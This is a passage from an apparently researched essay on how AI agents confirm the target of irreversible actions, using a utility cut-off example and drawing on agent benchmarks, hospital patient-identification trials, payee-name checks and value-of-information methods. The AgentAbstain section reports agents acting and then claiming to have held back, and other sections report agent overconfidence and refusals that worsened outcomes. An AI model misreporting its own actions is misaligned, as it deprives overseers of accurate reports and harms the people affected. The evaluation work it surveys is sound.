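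This is better evidence for the threshold and margin than the 60 tasks, because the scores are real measurements. But text similarity is easy to measure, whereas how well "J. Alvarez on Elm Street" fits Jorge depends on what the clerk has in mind, which no program can compute from the spelling.

Althoubi's checks establish whether an action can be carried out as written, and disconnecting Julia's power would pass them. The utility could still borrow the idea of quoting the text. Its disconnection tool could require a surname and house number along with the account number, and refuse if they disagree. A tool call with Julia's account number and Jorge's address would fail. But if the agent had wrongly settled on Julia from the start, all her details would match and the tool would cut off her power. Althoubi also constructed the errors himself, and real agents may make different ones. The 42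 commands and nine edits he collected from a Claude model were all valid.

### A separate authorisation for each merge

An agent that maintains the customer file can do harm by merging records as well as by acting on them. Suppose it suspects that J. Alvarez at number 14 and Jorge Alvarez at number 41 are one customer who moved down the street. It searches for "Jorge Alvarez, 14 Elm Street" and finds a match in an old mailing list. The match seems to confirm the suspicion, but the agent found it only by searching for that exact combination. Beránek (2026), in *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, calls this apparent verification and proposes that every change to which customer a record refers to should need its own authorisation.

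The agent could use the mailing list to decide what to look at next. To count in favour of a merge, the list would have to pass a separate check on the specific claim that the merge depends on, namely that both accounts belong to the same person. The agent's own confidence would not count as evidence, and two documents with a known common source would not count as independent confirmation. The check has three possible results:

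- PASS, if approved evidence supports everything the merge requires and no conflict remains.
- BREACH, if approved evidence contradicts the merge or shows that it breaks a rule.
- UNKNOWN_EVIDENCE, if support is missing or a conflict remains open. The merge then waits, although the two accounts may well belong to one person.

An unverified document can therefore delay a merge but can't justify one. The system would check the merge before the agent prepares it, and again just before it becomes permanent, in case the records or rules have changed. The second check would also help with the cut-off, since Jorge might close his account while the job is waiting.

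Nobody has tested the proposal. Beránek says it has not been implemented and describes an evaluation for others to run. The main unknown is how many correct merges it would delay, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri's gate did badly on this measure. The proposal also relies on whoever approves the evidence. If an official register wrongly lists Jorge at number 14 and the utility's policy trusts that register, the merge goes through.

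### Whether agents know when to ask

A gate made of prompts depends on the model recognizing when a target is unsettled. Three benchmarks measure something close to this ability. All three tested models older than the ones that always stopped when a search reported two matching records, so their scores probably understate how well the best current agents would do.

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 210 questions that each fit both an obscure answer and a better-known one. An agent could search the web, ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, or answer. GPT-5 did best, answering 13.7% of the questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the missing details, the best model reached 71.5%. They had rewritten any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking, so an agent that never asked was bound to do badly. The agents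 seldom asked, which is more telling than their low scores. When the researchers forced GPT-5 to ask eight questions before answering, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%.

Asking more did not help every model. GPT-4o-mini asked a question in 74% of its turns and was right only 7% of the time. 70.5% of GPT-5's failures came from answering after little or no questioning, while in 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, the model had asked and searched but still settled on the wrong candidate. A gate that forces a question would therefore help an agent like GPT-5 much more than one like Claude Sonnet 4. The question also has to distinguish the candidates. At the utility, asking "Is the customer behind on payments?" would not help if both Alvarezes are behind.

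An agent can also ask too much. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested assistants for car drivers, including on 50 tasks with ambiguous requests. The agent had to check the car's data first, such as a stored preference for the fastest route, and ask the driver only if the data didn't resolve the ambiguity. It failed if it asked a needless question or acted too early. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 46% of these tasks in all three attempts. GPT-5 solved 68% at least once but only 36% every time. About 90% of the GPT-5 failures the researchers analysed came from acting or asking before gathering the available information.

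Kirmayr and colleagues' scoring conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' rule that a likely guess never justifies an action. In the original example, the unpaid bills point strongly to Jorge. An assistant built for the car benchmark would therefore choose him, but under the stricter rule it would still have to ask, because the clerk could have confused two customers or misread a list. The looser approach seems right for a route to Paris, which the driver can change a minute later, but it is much harder to defend for cutting off a customer.

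Extra checks have so far done little to improve consistency. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a competition entry on the car benchmark in which a program checked Claude Opus 4.8's drafts before they took effect. The entry solved 16 of 30 hidden tasks in all three attempts, one more than the organisers' baseline. It solved eight of the ten ambiguous tasks at least once and four every time. The checks removed some mistakes, but the model still wrote a different draft on each attempt.

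In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, with 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask.

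Pairs with an ambiguous request were harder than most, and no model got more than 53.3% of them right. Pairs in which two sources conflicted were the hardest, with an average of 28%. In one, a file's own details listed its version as 2024, while a registry listed it as 2025. An agent would face the same kind of conflict if a billing system and a metering system listed different customers for the same address.

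The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that required only information. When the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool result.

Across all the tasks where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have held back in 2.6% of runs. At the utility, the clerk would read that the agent was waiting for an answer when it had already shut off Julia's power.

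## The view that a person should confirm the target before the action

On this view, a person should see the target and the action together and confirm both, however careful the agent is, because only that person knows which target they meant. Suppose that, before Julia loses her power, the billing system shows the clerk a message: "Disconnect Julia Alvarez, 14 Elm Street, balance $0?" The clerk was thinking of a man who owes seven months of bills, and would probably refuse. If the billing system itself waits for the clerk's confirmation, an agent that wrongly claims to be holding back still can't cut off the power.

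Hospitals have had staff confirm the patient's identity before acting for decades, and banks now do something similar for payments. Studies covering millions of hospital orders have measured how much the checks help.

### Two identifiers and a pause before surgery

The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), the current standards of a body that accredits US hospitals, require staff to identify each patient by at least two details, such as a medical record number and a telephone number. A room number or other location doesn't count, since the patient who was there may have gone home. An address is unreliable at the utility for the same reason, because customers move.

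An operation needs three further checks:

1. Beforehand, staff verify that they have the right procedure, patient and site. The patient takes part if possible.
2. If the surgeon could operate in more than one place, such as the left or right knee, a practitioner who will be present marks the correct one. The mark has to stay visible after staff have cleaned and draped the skin.
3. Immediately before the first incision, the whole team stops for a "time-out" and agrees on who the patient is, where the site is and what the procedure is.

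Hospitals have had to follow the surgical steps for two decades, according to the Joint Commission's *Right Patient, Right Care*. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the mistakes these rules are meant to prevent. In one, a man lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as a patient who was due to have one removed. In the other, a team let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened somebody else's record, which contained an order not to resuscitate.

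Checking a patient's identity at the bedside is an old and sensible rule, but Weatherford and colleagues describe the check as error-prone, and staff sometimes skip it. The best measurements are of a narrower problem, in which a doctor enters a computer order for the wrong patient.

### A click compared with retyping

Researchers can find many wrong-patient orders automatically by looking for an order that a clinician places, cancels within ten minutes, and then places for a different patient within the next ten. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 such events and found that 170 were real errors. With this measure, they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page about the group's research, gives the rate as 58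 per 100,000 orders. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital.

Adelman and colleagues then assigned 4,028 clinicians at random to three groups. One group ordered as usual. Another saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. The third couldn't open the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, gender and age. Over 901,776 ordering sessions, the click lowered the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16% and retyping lowered them by 40%. The 95% confidence intervals for the two odds ratios, 0.72 to 0.98 and 0.50 to 0.71, don't overlap.

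Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied five emergency departments where clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. Lombardi (2016), in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, describes an eight-week project in which clinicians typed the patient's initials and year of birth.

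| What the clinician had to do | How the researchers compared results | Reduction in wrong-patient orders | Average time per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click once | Randomised trial | 16% | – |
| Wait 2.5 seconds, then confirm | Before and after, with inpatients as a control | 30% | 4.2 seconds |
| Type initials and birth year | Before and after | 35% | 6.2 seconds |
| Type initials, gender and age | Randomised trial | 40% | 6.6 seconds |

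Retyping may help by making clinicians think about who the patient is, but some of the benefit may come simply from the pause, since Green and colleagues got a 30% reduction without making anybody type. The results can't show how much each contributes, because the projects took place in different hospitals and only the single click and the retyping of initials, gender and age were compared in the same trial.

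Lombardi points out one way retyping can fail. The box that asked for the initials and birth year covered about three quarters of the screen, and the open record's header was still visible behind it. A doctor who had opened the wrong record could copy the details from the header and pass the check, because the computer would be comparing that record with itself.

The benefit seems to last. Two years after the change, the rate in Green and colleagues' departments was still 24.8% lower than before. The confirmation box took 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error it prevented, or about 1,300 boxes at 4.2 seconds each.

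All these figures count only mistakes that the clinician noticed and corrected within minutes, and nobody knows what share of all wrong-patient orders that is. If the checks mainly stop slips that doctors would have caught anyway, they prevent less harm than the percentages suggest. This limitation matters more for agents, because the clerk who has handed a job to an agent may never look at Julia's account again.

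### Making the wrong patient look wrong

A photograph can help a doctor notice that the wrong record is open, without clicking or typing anything. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients in a Boston emergency department. There were 133 wrong-patient events per 100,000 orders when the record showed a photograph, compared with 186 when it didn't. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and clinicians, the odds of such an event were 43% lower with a photograph. The department spent less than $1,600 on equipment to take the pictures.

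Nobody assigned the photographs at random, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one. That difference probably hid some of the benefit, because clinicians made fewer of these mistakes with very sick patients. Salmasian and colleagues also argue that errors fell as more patients had photographs, but the fall was small. After the campaign began, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about two percentage points a month. If photographs accounted for the whole gap between 186 and 133, the overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 each month, but the reported fall was 0.19. Either the photographs did less than the main comparison suggests, or something else was raising the error rate.

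Other hospitals have had similar results. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of these events in a children's hospital system. Changing names can help too. Columbia University describes a newborn intensive care unit that began including the mother's first name in babies' registered names, using "Wendysgirl Jackson" instead of "Babygirl Jackson", for example. The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%.

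A trial in New York found no clear benefit from one plausible safeguard, limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time. US guidance used to recommend this limit so that doctors couldn't return from an interruption to the wrong record. The trial randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one record or four. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 per 100,000 ordering sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial may have missed a small benefit, because clinicians who could open four records still had only one open in two thirds of their sessions. When Weatherford and colleagues revised the guidance, they removed the one-record limit and strengthened the advice to show photographs. They found that clinicians subject to such limits had resorted to risky shortcuts, such as using a colleague's login.

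A utility has no reason to photograph its customers, but it could show the clerk details that would help them notice when they have the wrong customer. Before a cut-off, Julia's zero balance would be more useful than her account number, which the clerk wouldn't recognize.

### Name checks on bank payments

A bank transfer goes to an account number, and for a long time UK banks ignored the name that the customer entered with it. One mistyped digit could send the rent to a stranger. Confirmation of Payee, a UK service that started in 2020, compares the two before the payer sends the money:

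1. The payer enters the recipient's name, account number and sort code, which identifies the bank branch.
2. The payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name belongs to that account.
3. The payer sees one of four results: a match, a close match, no match, or a notice that the check is unavailable.
4. The payer decides whether to go ahead.

Intelligent Finance's *Helping you make safer payments* explains that when the payer enters a name close to the account holder's, the service also shows the real name. When the names don't match, the payer gets only a warning. The service reveals a name only to somebody who nearly knew it already, which is a reasonable compromise between helping honest payers and protecting strangers' privacy. The payer can still send the money after a warning.

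The EU's version, Verification of Payee, has applied since October 2025 and works much the same way. PKO Bank Polski, a Polish bank, joined in September 2026. Its notice, *Safer euro payments* (2026), lists differences in punctuation or word order as examples of a close match. For a close match, the bank sends back the full name, and the payer remains responsible for the decision. The US is at an earlier stage. According to PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026), the Federal Reserve introduced a name-checking tool for financial institutions in January.

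Claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59% since the UK service began, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026). UK payment firms now run more than two million checks a day. The reduction is larger than in any of the hospital studies, but the evidence is weaker because there was no control group and banks made other changes over those years. Claims also leave out people who never noticed the mistake or didn't ask for their money back.

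Payers seem to take the warnings seriously. Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026) reports that customers of one Australian bank abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match" result. Some of them may have been paying the right person under a nickname, so the figure doesn't show how many mistakes the check prevented.

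The payment check works because the name and the record come from different sources. This gives it one clear advantage over Lombardi's box, since the payer enters the name before seeing the other bank's answer and has no header to copy it from.

An agent could easily undo this advantage. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alvarez Plumbing, and the agent mistakenly opens the record for Alvarez Painting. If it copies both the name and the account number from that record, the bank will report a match. The check can catch the error only if the agent takes the name from the user's request.

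### Two people for a biometric match

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Such a system works out who somebody is by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database of faces. The people who check the match must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

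Police, migration, border and asylum authorities don't need the two separate checks where EU or national law considers them disproportionate. This exception could cover some of the uses in which a false match does the most harm. A 2026 amendment postponed the duty to December 2, 2027.

How much the second person adds depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them would wrongly approve a false match with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both approve it is

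$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each person approves 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both approve 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the figure rises to 12%, and if they always make the same mistakes it is 20%, the same as for one person. Two officers who look at the same blurry photograph beside the same suggested name could easily make the same mistake. The word "separately" in the Article should prevent one officer from simply following the other, but it doesn't require them to use different evidence. People have approved wrong targets before arrests, raids and military strikes.

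### Approving an action and establishing the target

An agent may ask for permission without asking about the target. Matt Robb gave Muse "always allow" permission for a type of action before there was any buyer or address to check. If Muse had then sent Robb's address to the wrong buyer, he would have had no chance to notice.

The utility could put the question to the clerk in several ways:

- "Allow the agent to disconnect customers?" This approves the type of action and says nothing about whom it will affect.
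- "Disconnect J. Alvarez on Elm Street?" This repeats the clerk's own words, which fit both customers. The clerk would approve it even if the agent had chosen Julia.
- "Disconnect Julia Alvarez, 14 Elm Street, balance $0?" A clerk who reads it will see the mistake, but one who has approved two hundred cut-offs that morning may not read it.
- "What is the customer's house number?" The clerk answers 41 without seeing the agent's choice, the billing system compares that with Julia's record, and the cut-off stops.

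The first three ask for approval, while the last requires the clerk to identify the target again. It works like the payment check because the clerk's answer comes from outside the record the agent chose.

The billing system should write the confirmation message, using the account number in the call to the disconnection tool to look up the name and address to display. If the agent writes the message, it may describe Jorge at number 41 while the call contains Julia's account number. The clerk would see the correct customer and approve the call, which would disconnect Julia.

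The hospital trials support this design only indirectly. A doctor who places an order has usually chosen the patient and knows something about them. The clerk may have given the agent a list of overdue accounts without thinking about any one customer, and so would have to look up the house number. If the clerk takes it from the agent's summary, they are copying from the header again. An overdue-bills report produced before the agent started work would be a better source.

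A clerk who knows exactly which customer to disconnect can still miss a wrong target. Suppose the clerk means to disconnect Jorge at number 41, and the account shows that address, but an old error has linked it to Julia's meter at number 14. The screen shows no mismatch, so Julia will lose her power unless someone checks the meter at the house.

Hospitals deal with a similar problem by scanning a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving care. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which facilities with electronic identification put blood in a tube labeled for another patient less than a third as often as those that relied on manual checks. But staff can defeat the check by scanning a spare copy of the wristband away from the bed, because the computer accepts the scan even though nobody has checked the patient.

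A technician who visits Elm Street could compare the serial number on the meter with the one on the work order, and knock on the door to ask who lives there. If the utility disconnects customers remotely, no technician is there to check. The utility could phone first, but it would have to reach whoever lives where the meter actually is. If it called the number on Jorge's account, he would confirm that he owed the money, and Julia's power would still be cut off.

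## The view that checking should depend on the cost of error and of delay

On this view, an agent should look something up or ask a question only when the harm it can expect to prevent outweighs the money, effort and delay involved. Sending a technician to Elm Street to compare serial numbers, for example, would take an hour, and the meter would nearly always be the right one. A utility following this rule would check before almost every cut-off but rarely before a reminder letter, and in an emergency it would sometimes skip the check.

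The idea comes from decision theory. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) showed how to value information before making a decision. Information has value only if it could change what the decision-maker does, so asking the clerk would be pointless if the agent would cut off Julia whatever the answer.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this reasoning to software assistants. His test system, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option had one value if the user wanted help and another if not, and the system picked the option with the highest expected value. In practice, it did nothing below a lower probability threshold, asked between that and an upper threshold, and acted above the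 upper one. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the system should act at a lower probability.

### When a check pays for itself

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent has the right target, $L$ the loss if it doesn't, $s$ the share of wrong targets that the check catches, and $c$ the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. The check removes a share $s$ of that, so it is worthwhile when

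$$s(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose the agent is 98% likely to have the right customer, and cutting off the wrong one does $20,000 of harm on average. Asking the clerk for the house number costs $5 of working time and catches 90% of wrong targets. The question then prevents 0.9 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $360 of harm on average. Skipping it makes sense only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{sL} \approx 0.9997$$

which means fewer than one wrong target in 3,600 cut-offs. For a reminder letter that does $20 of harm if it reaches the wrong person, the same question would prevent only 36 cents of harm, so the agent should just send the letter.

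The simple rule leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly stops a share $f$ of correct actions and each needless stop costs $D$, the right-hand side becomes $c + fpD$. At the 10% false-alarm rate of Althoubi's command checker and $50 per needless stop, false alarms would add $4.90 to the cost of each check. That hardly matters for a cut-off, but it would nearly double the cost of a $5 question.

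The value of a second check depends on the errors that the first one missed. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of this kind for a chain of agents, where each step can inherit a mistake from the one before. Moving to a stronger check is worthwhile only if the extra share of inherited errors it catches, multiplied by how often they occur and what they cost, covers the added expense. After the $5 question, $40 of expected harm remains per cut-off, so an $80 technician's visit would not be worthwhile, although it would be if it were the only check. The model also shows why even a perfect check can prevent little harm when most errors arise after it. For example, an agent could confirm that the clerk means Jorge and then type Julia's account number.

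Sometimes the agent shouldn't act even after a check has confirmed the target. In the example, about 0.2% of the cut-offs that pass the question would still disconnect the wrong customer, so the expected loss from each cut-off that passes is about $41. If cutting Jorge off today is worth less than that to the utility, the agent should leave his power on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* As the possible loss grows, the best choice can move from acting, to checking, to declining without a check, because by then no answer from an imperfect check could justify acting.

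### When delay does the harm

The calculation is different for an agent that dispatches ambulances, because the delay from checking can harm the patient. Suppose a wrong address would delay the ambulance by ten minutes, and asking the caller to repeat the address takes one minute. With $p$ and $s$ as before, asking saves an average of 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds, but takes 60 seconds. The agent should therefore send the ambulance without asking. Asking first would save time only if the agent were less than about 89% sure of the address.

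This treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, but for some patients the tenth minute is much worse than the first. The dispatcher can also avoid most of the trade-off by sending the ambulance at once and confirming the address while it is on the road. Asking then adds almost no delay, so it is worth doing even when the agent is nearly certain.

Refusing to act can also do harm. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents in public safety, covers 840 episodes with three leading models and finds that simply refusing more often made things worse. An attacker's false instruction is a different problem from an ambiguous address, but an agent that does nothing in response to either can leave someone without help.

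### Agents that estimate the value of a question

An agent rarely knows $p$ or $s$, so recent methods have a language model estimate them or something equivalent. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, do this in four steps:

1. The model lists what the user might mean and assigns each possibility a probability. Call this set of beliefs $b$.
2. It works out $V(b)$, the expected value of the best action on those beliefs.
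3. For each question $q$ it might ask, it imagines the possible answers $y$, updates its beliefs to $b_y$, and works out the best action again.
4. It asks the question with the largest net gain, or acts if no question has a positive one.

The value of a question is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

and the agent asks only if this exceeds $c$. The simple rule is a special case, in which $s(1-p)L$ is the value of the check.

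Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online with vague instructions. They compared it with methods that asked a fixed number of questions, asked until the model's confidence passed a threshold, or never asked. They tuned the thresholds and numbers of questions separately for each task and cost. Their method needed no tuning and did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

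The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on the animal and disease tasks, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. Correctly identifying the animal earned 1 point, and a correct diagnosis earned 10.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
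| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the cost of asking was highest, an agent that never asked questions would have done better. The model apparently overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, which is a problem because the method matters most when the stakes are high.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also consider that the user may correct a mistake afterwards. In simulated household tasks, their agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, asking first often brought no benefit. But at the utility, a correction would come too late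 to save Julia's medicine.

Wang and colleagues apply the approach to facts that an agent has stored. Their example is a delivery address saved sixty days ago, which the agent can use unchecked for printed documents but should confirm before shipping something valuable. In one experiment, they kept the action and evidence fixed and changed only the size of the loss. Their gate, AMV-Guard, checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones.

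In a simulated set of phone tasks, AMV-Guard spent 38.3% less on checks than an agent that checked everything. It let no harmful actions through, while the other agent let them through in 23.7% of cases. This was partly because AMV-Guard could decline to act when checks were unreliable or unavailable. It went ahead in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% for the agent that checked everything. When the researchers moved the core of AMV-Guard's gate to a second simulator, it let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases, slightly more than the 6.3% for checking everything, but it completed 28% of tasks instead of 11%.

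Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, skip the explicit sum and train a small model to decide whether an agent's next action should go ahead, wait for a person's confirmation, or be refused. Two language models labelled 9,203 proposed actions from office software and existing benchmarks, and the researchers settled disagreements and reviewed the whole test set. If the guard doesn't refuse, it compares its probabilities for executing, $p_E$, and for asking, $p_A$. The action goes ahead if

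$$\frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A} \geq \tau$$

The operator sets the confidence threshold $\tau$ by hand. The value that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system, so the threshold was higher for the more dangerous service.

The guard made the right decision in 91.0% of test cases, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other models. It asked for confirmation in 5.1% of the cases where it should have let the action through, and let 5.0% of the actions that needed confirmation go ahead without it. The other models had no training on these labels, so the comparison favours the guard. On an email service absent from its training, its accuracy fell to 85.4% and its rate of needless questions rose to 16.5%. Reviewing an action took 1.57 seconds, which is a short delay for a check before a cut-off.

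Chen and colleagues' labels also contain a fixed rule that the guard should ask whenever a description fits several records, and before any single irreversible action with a large impact, even if the user has authorised it. For Julia's power, this rule comes close to requiring a check every time.

### The chance of being right is hard to know

Agents are often much too confident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models attempted 100 programming tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance that each result was correct. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but its reviewer's average estimate was 77%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the figures were 35% and 73%. When reviewers were told to look for bugs, the share of failed attempts they rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. Identifying the right customer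 is a different task, and these models are no longer the newest, so the gap may be a different size for agents doing that work now.

A lookup can make the problem worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools that fetch evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. An agent could become overconfident in a similar way if a tool returns one J. Alvarez and hides the other.

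Training makes an agent's confidence more accurate, but not accurate enough for this purpose. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its eventual success, and cut the average gap between the two from 0.42 to below 0.12. The utility's decision depends on telling 0.98 from 0.9997, a difference of less than 0.02. If the agent reports 0.9999 when it is right 98% of the time, the rule puts the value of the question at $1.80 instead of $360, and the agent skips it to save $5.

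The utility could estimate $p$ from its own records instead of asking the agent. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 3,600, it would need about 10,800 audited cut-offs with no mistakes. Even then, the average would understate the risk in the case of J. Alvarez on Elm Street, because Jorge has a namesake on his street and most customers don't.

### Whose loss counts

The methods above mostly measure value to the person giving the instructions. Horvitz compares the expected value of acting and not acting "for the user", and the agents built by Dong and colleagues and by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues weigh the user's goals against the user's effort. Julia isn't the user. If a wrongful cut-off costs the utility only $200 in credits and staff time, asking the question saves the utility $3.60 on average but costs it $5. A utility that counted only its own losses would skip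 the check and leave Julia to bear the rest of the $20,000.

Making the company pay for the full harm would fix the incentive, provided victims complain and can prove their losses. It still wouldn't give Julia any say in the risk. Chen and colleagues' guard can also account for a user's stated risk tolerance. That is reasonable when the user would bear the consequences, but a clerk who dislikes interruptions shouldn't be able to accept risks on Julia's behalf.

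Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss function "encodes whose costs count and how much", and recommend auditing it when people set it by hand. Their simulators leave out reputational damage, delayed effects and harm to people outside the task, so a harm rate of zero applies only to the losses they modelled.

Some harms, such as a night without a breathing machine, have no agreed dollar value, but the utility often doesn't need an exact one. With $p$ at 0.98, the $5 question is worth asking if a wrong cut-off does more than about $278 of harm, and almost anyone would put the harm higher than that. The exact value starts to matter when the agent seems nearly infallible. At $p = 0.9999$, the break-even loss is about $55,600, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to check.

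### The case for checking whatever the odds

Those who want a check every time object to treating permission as a matter of probability. They argue that the clerk authorised the agent to cut off one particular customer, and that a 98% chance of having found him doesn't give the agent permission to cut off somebody else the other 2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues, whose look-or-ask standard contains no probabilities or prices, cite as a precedent the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of agency law, which covers people who act for others. Under that summary, someone who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

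*SafeCommit* (2026) turns a similar principle into a procedure. The system keeps a set of plausible states of the world and allows an action only if it would be safe in all of them. Otherwise, it looks for a check that takes little effort, has few side effects, and could rule out the states in which the action would be unsafe. If Julia is the only J. Alvarez who fits the agent's evidence in one plausible state, the system delays the cut-off, however likely Jorge is to be the right match.

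It is hard to decide what counts as plausible. Jorge might have moved out this morning, or an old error might have linked his account to Julia's meter. A system that considered every such possibility could hardly ever cut anyone off, but if it ignores the unlikely ones, it is still using a probability threshold. The strict rule does have a practical advantage, because nobody can get around it with an optimistic estimate of $p$ or a low figure for $L$.

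Checking before every irreversible action can also take little time. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) compares two planning rules, which both require a robot to settle any relevant doubt before it does something it can't undo. Under one of the rules, reading a single serial plate, which took 5.7 seconds, was enough in 17 of 19 such cases. In 27 further runs, checks before irreversible actions took 39.9 seconds under both rules. One of the rules also led to 21 checks before reversible actions, and its typical run needed 32 physical actions, compared with 24 under the other. The whole difference came from skipping checks where a mistake would only have wasted time.

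For most cut-offs, the strict rule and the cost rule lead to the same $5 question. The rules can also agree about the ambulance, since Zhao and colleagues allow an agent to act and disclose its doubt while the action can still be undone, and a dispatcher can redirect an ambulance on the road. They conflict when the action is urgent and hard to undo, and the agent can't check the target in time. Suppose a caller reports a gas leak at the Alvarez house on Elm Street and hangs up. An agent following the strict rule would leave the gas on at both possible houses while it tried to call back. Under the cost rule, it would shut off the gas at both, because a cold night in the wrong house is much less harmful than an explosion.

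## How often records are linked to the wrong person

The utility needs to know how likely its agent is to have the right customer before it can decide whether a check is worth $5, and the agent's own estimate is a poor guide. A match score from record-linkage software seems more dependable. Hospitals and statistical agencies have used such scores to link records for decades, and researchers have checked tens of thousands of pairs by hand to see how often the software linked records from two different people.

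### How a match score works

Most scoring software builds on a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. The software compares two records field by field, and the weight of each field depends on two probabilities:

- $m$ is the probability that the field agrees if both records describe the same person. It falls short of 1 because people move house and clerks mistype.
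- $u$ is the probability that the field agrees if the records describe different people. For sex it is about a half, and for a postcode it is tiny.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Census Longitudinal Dataset, Methodology and Quality Assessment, 2006-2011* gives the formulas. A field that agrees adds

$$\log_2\frac{m}{u}$$

to the score, and a field that disagrees adds

$$\log_2\frac{1-m}{1-u}$$

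which in practice is always negative. Since the logarithms are to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person.

The software then links pairs that score above an upper threshold, leaves apart those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a clerk for review. *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model* (Winkler, 2000) explains that, for any fixed limits on the two kinds of error, this rule sends the fewest possible pairs to the clerk, provided that the underlying probabilities are right.

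*Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017) gives the values used to link hospital records in England. Suppose a boy goes into hospital in Leeds in March, and a boy with the same birth date and postcode goes into hospital in York in October. The hospitals' own patient numbers differ, and one record lacks the NHS number, which identifies a patient nationally.

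| Field | Result | $m$ | $u$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of birth | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.03226 | 4.88 |
| Month of birth | Agrees | 0.94 | 0.08333 | 3.50 |
| Year of birth | Agrees | 0.91 | 0.05 | 4.19 |
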